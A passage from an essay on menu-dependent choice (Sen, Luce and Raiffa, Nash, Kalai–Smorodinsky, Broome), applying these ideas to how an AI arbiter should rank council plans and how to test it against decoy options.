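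Another guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. He takes an 80-gram slice when the only other slice is 100 grams. If the host adds a 120-gram slice, he takes the 100-gram one. He doesn't take the new slice, yet adding it reverses his choice between the other two, just as plan D reversed the council's.

In the last example, a distant acquaintance invites somebody to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. Then the acquaintance mentions that there will be cocaine too, and she stays at home. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating what she chooses from what she cares about. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and cocaine least. The first invitation could lead to either kind of tea, and she is willing to take the chance. The mention of cocaine tells her which kind it would be. Sen called this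 the *epistemic value* of a menu, meaning what a chooser can learn from it.

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest whose manners stop him from taking the largest slice may be delighted if the host puts it on his plate. An AI arbiter is more like the host, since it takes nothing for itself, so those manners can't justify recommendations that depend on the menu. The justification has to come from the parties or their situation.

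### What an added option can change

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner with a good reason to change his order when the menu grows. A restaurant offers steak and fish, and he orders the fish because the kitchen might be mediocre and ruin a steak. The waiter then says there are also frog's legs and fried snails. In the diner's experience only good restaurants serve those, so he changes his order to steak.

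An added plan can inform a council in the same way. Suppose an arbiter has recommended plan A, with its large playground and weekly minibus. Some older residents then submit plan H, in which volunteers drive people to the clinic and the council builds a small play area. Both groups score H at 50 and plan B at 60. But the draft of H mentions that nine residents need dialysis three times a week. The older residents' average score of 40 for plan A had hidden this, because most of them visit the clinic once a month. The arbiter now recommends B, whose minibus runs three days a week, because of what it learned about the residents from H.

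Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate cases like these from the last apple. The diner can describe what he cares about, the quality of the steak, without mentioning the menu, whereas the guest can't explain her concern about taking the last apple without saying what else was in the bowl. This distinction provides a check, because if information justifies a shift, the same information should produce it without the added option. For example, the diner would have ordered steak from the short menu if a friend had vouched for the kitchen.

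An added or deleted option can also change what a party could reasonably have hoped for. Suppose a playgroup and a lunch club share a hall for ten hours a week, each wants as many hours as possible, and neither can use it until they agree. An arbiter gives them five hours each. It then emerges that the playgroup's licence limits it to five hours. Should the arbiter still recommend five hours each, now that this is the most the playgroup could get?

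The recommendation should stay the same under the rule John Nash proposed in 1950. The five-hour split is still available, and the playgroup has lost only options it wasn't going to get. Two parties who would choose that split from the full set of options could have agreed beforehand to ignore the rest.

Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator would change the recommendation. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' retelling of the argument, the arbitrator looks at how far each party falls short of the best it could get, as a rough measure of its disappointment. Before the licence came up, each party was five hours short. Now the playgroup has everything it could have, while the lunch club is still five hours short, so the arbitrator thinks both should give something up. The amount depends on the rule. The rule Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 gives both parties the same percentage of their best result,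 which is 3 hours 20 minutes for the playgroup and 6 hours 40 minutes for the club. Making the shortfalls equal in hours gives the playgroup 2½ hours and the club 7½.

Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson, who asks why a compromise shouldn't be allowed to move against a party when the options that disappear mainly favoured that party. The playgroup might answer that it needs the hall no less than before. The two sides disagree about what a compromise divides. If it divides hours according to what each party would gain, the licence changes nothing below five hours. If it divides concessions, the licence matters a great deal, because the playgroup can no longer claim to be giving up the other five.

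This argument depends on which plans are possible, and a list of submitted plans often omits many of them. If the council could have funded plan E all along, the families' best available result was already 100 before an official added E to the prompt. Someone applying Kalai and Smorodinsky's method carefully would have used 100 from the start, so listing E would not change the recommendation.

Finally, the menu can change what choosing an option expresses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an example from Gaertner and Xu in which a reader chooses the government's newspaper while several are on sale. When the government bans all but its own paper and one that is fairly sympathetic to it, the reader stops reading newspapers. The government's paper is no worse than before, but buying it would now look like going along with the ban.

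An arbiter could be in a similar position. Suppose a company and its staff disagree about shifts, and the menu contains the company's rota, two rotas from the staff, and a month's postponement. The arbiter considers the company's rota the best and recommends it. If the company had deleted both staff rotas before asking, the arbiter might recommend postponement instead, to avoid endorsing the way the company drew up the list. Many people would want an arbiter to do this, even though it violates alpha, since the company's rota was chosen from the longer menu and is still on the shorter one.

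### Describing the options more fully

A defender of alpha can accept all of these choices and deny that any of them is inconsistent. The examples seem to violate alpha only because they describe the options too briefly. The first guest's options are more specific than an apple or nothing. She ranks taking an apple and leaving one above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. This single ranking explains both of her choices, because her favourite option is available when the bowl holds two apples but not when it holds one.

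Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. They replace each option *x* on a menu *S* with a pair, (*x*, *E*), where *E* is the set of menus from which choosing *x* amounts to the same thing in the respects that matter. For the first guest, menus with a single apple go into one set and those with more go into another. They prove that if the original choices satisfy alpha, the redescribed choices do too. Sometimes the redescribed choices fit a single ranking even when the original ones violated alpha.

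Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add a list of prohibitions. Each prohibition names a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it, such as an apple when it is the only one. A chooser is then rational if they always choose the best option the norm permits. They present this as a way for Sen's criticism and the traditional theory to coexist.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't treat manners as absolute. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. The list of prohibitions also suits arbitration badly, because an arbitrator who considers each party's disappointment sees settlements as better or worse and regards none as forbidden.

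They also deny that redescription answers Sen, even in their own more flexible version. To sort the menus into sets, a theorist must already know that the guest cares about leaving an apple for others. Otherwise the theorist has no reason to separate one-apple bowls from two-apple bowls, and the guest's choices look erratic. Redescription therefore depends on looking beyond the choices to the chooser's aims, as Sen said theorists would have to do.

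### Maurice stays at home

Redescription can also go too far. The council's AI system picked B from A and B, then picked A once plan D was listed. If the options are redescribed to include whether D was listed, the system prefers "A with D listed" to "B with D listed", and "B without D" to "A without D". These preferences don't conflict. But if every menu gets its own set of options like this, no menu is ever part of another, so no pattern of choices can violate alpha.

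The philosopher John Broome made this objection with an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses at length. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. That is a circle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he has four options, which he ranks in this order:

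1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Splitting an option in this way removes the circle. But anybody with circular preferences could do the same, so the requirement that preferences be transitive would rule nothing out.

Broome proposed two possible limits. The *principle of individuation* counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The *requirement of indifference* allows Maurice to list the two kinds of staying at home separately, but he must value them equally unless the difference gives him a reason not to. If looking cowardly doesn't give him such a reason, his preferences are still circular.

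Both limits require judging which preferences are reasonable, and followers of David Hume reject such judgements. They hold that reason can test a person's preferences against one another but can't condemn any of them alone. James Dreier tried to avoid the judgement by asking only whether Maurice himself cares about the comparison between the mountains and home. If he does, he should be able to say that he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou replies with Mauricette, whose preferences form the same circle for a different reason. She is homesick in Rome whenever she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her explanation is as good as Maurice's, but it concerns Rome, so Dreier's question, which is about the mountains and home, doesn't reveal it.

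For an AI arbiter, Broome's approach looks better than Dreier's. Waterschoot and colleagues found that asking a language model what it cared about is unreliable. The Humean worry about respecting people's tastes matters little here, because it is the residents' tastes that deserve respect, not the arbiter's. A council can reasonably insist that two versions of plan A count as different only if the difference affects what the families and the older residents are owed. "A, after the council turned down a worse version of A" gives both groups exactly what A gives them, so under this rule it counts as the same option.

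Broome's principle identifies the question at issue in the dispute over the hall, but doesn't settle it. Followers of Nash and those of Kalai and Smorodinsky disagree about whether "five hours, out of a possible ten" differs from "five hours, out of a possible five" in a way that matters to fairness.

### Why an arbiter has less freedom than a dinner guest

Sen's choosers don't have to answer to a losing side. The polite guest, for example, denies only himself an apple. An arbiter does have to answer to one, because it decides what other people get, often from a menu that those people helped to write.

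This makes every kind of menu dependence open to abuse, including the legitimate kinds. A group can inflate its apparent hopes by submitting an extreme plan. If the company in the dispute about shifts secretly prefers a postponement, it could delete the staff's rotas to provoke a protest from the arbiter. True information is harder to misuse, though a group can still choose which needs to mention. A private person can live with being a little easy to steer, but parties who know how to steer an arbiter will soon fill its menu with plans that nobody wants.

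Fairness between disputes is a second reason for strictness. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, a discussion of Broome's theory of fairness, we can't tell whether someone has been treated fairly without comparing their treatment with that of others. Comparing the two towns, one with plan D and one without, shows that it is unfair to give them different minibus services. A single guest's dinners on Friday and Saturday involve no such comparison between people.

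An arbiter can treat people equally and still take the menu into account. *Treating Broome Fairly* describes a case in which three people have equally strong claims to a good, which can go either to a particular one of them or to the other two. Either choice treats equal claims unequally. If the arbiter could also withhold the good from everyone, it could treat the claims equally, though it would help no one. So the available options can affect what fairness allows, but they do so through their bearing on people's claims.

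Sen also points out in his 1997 paper that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A council with one budget can't wait until it has worked out how to weigh a playground against a minibus. It would hardly matter if a private person switched between two plans they couldn't rank, but it would matter if an arbiter did so when deciding between two towns. This is another reason for an arbiter to use a fixed tie-breaking order.

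The losing side also has a right to check the reasons. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can never be certain that somebody is choosing incoherently. An apparent violation of alpha shows either that the choices are incoherent or that the observer has left something the chooser cares about out of the options, and there is no limit to what a person might care about. It seems decent to assume the second explanation for a private chooser, but if we assumed it for an arbiter, the older residents would have to accept that some unstated concern might justify any decision against them.

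A council can remove most of that uncertainty by saying in advance what it will consider. For example, it might announce that it will consider only each group's scores and any documented medical need. A shift in its recommendation that these factors don't explain is then an error by the council's own standard. But nobody foresees everything, and a council that discovers a relevant consideration late will have to reopen the question with both groups instead of quietly taking it into account.

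### Four plans that an official might add

These standards lead to different answers depending on which option is added. In the table, the shift is from B to A, except for plan H, where it is from A to B.

| Added plan | Where the shift is an error | Where it can be right |
|---|---|---|
| D, a worse version of A | Nash; Kalai–Smorodinsky; Broome's principle; a council that announced its criteria | If D reveals how strongly people feel, or the scores are uncertain |
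| E, an extreme that favours the families | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky, if E has only now become possible |
| N, a near-copy of B | Nash; Kalai–Smorodinsky; Broome's principle; a council that announced its criteria | If many independent copies are evidence of support |
| H, which reveals a need | Nash, if the need isn't part of the plans' descriptions | Sen; Broome's principle; a council that counts medical need |

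A shift caused by a **dominated decoy** is the hardest to defend. Adding plan D doesn't change the best result either group could have hoped for, and rejecting a plan that both groups dislike doesn't express a view of either group. The best case for a shift comes from Maskin's argument that a plan ranked between two others shows how far apart a voter thinks they are. But the council's scores already show this directly, and if they are exact, knowing that A beats D adds no information.

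Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the extreme option. Someone who follows Nash will call the move to A an error. Someone who follows Kalai and Smorodinsky will welcome it if new money has just made E possible. If E was possible all along, they should say that the earlier calculation was wrong because it understated what the families were giving up. Neither would accept an arbiter that moves to A simply because A is now in the middle of the list. A council that wants each group's best possible result to affect the recommendation should therefore say so beforehand, and work out that result from everything it could fund, whoever submitted it.

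**The near-duplicate**, N, gives no reason to move from B to A, since the case for B is as strong as it was. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, however, the recommendation would move to N itself, because N gives each group at least 69% of its best available result, compared with 67% under A or B. If several groups of residents had independently proposed plans like B, that might show wide support for B, which would count in its favour. Even then, it would be safer to count the residents than the plans.

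**An option that reveals need** is, in principle, the most defensible reason for changing a recommendation, but it is also the hardest to recognise from outside. Plan H reveals a need, but it is also a decoy. B scores higher than H for both groups, while A scores higher than H only for the families, so an attraction effect would also move the arbiter from A to B. The scores therefore can't show whether the system responded to the needs of the nine dialysis patients or only to how good B looked beside H.

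A tester can check whether the system is responding to the need or to the presence of plan H by running four versions of the prompt, with and without H, and with and without the sentence about dialysis. If the system is responding to the need, it should recommend B whenever the sentence is there, even if H isn't. If it recommends B whenever H is there, even without the sentence, the older residents have won for a bad reason, and they could lose the minibus next time for the same reason. The council could also let residents submit facts separately from plans, so that nobody has to invent a plan to mention a need.
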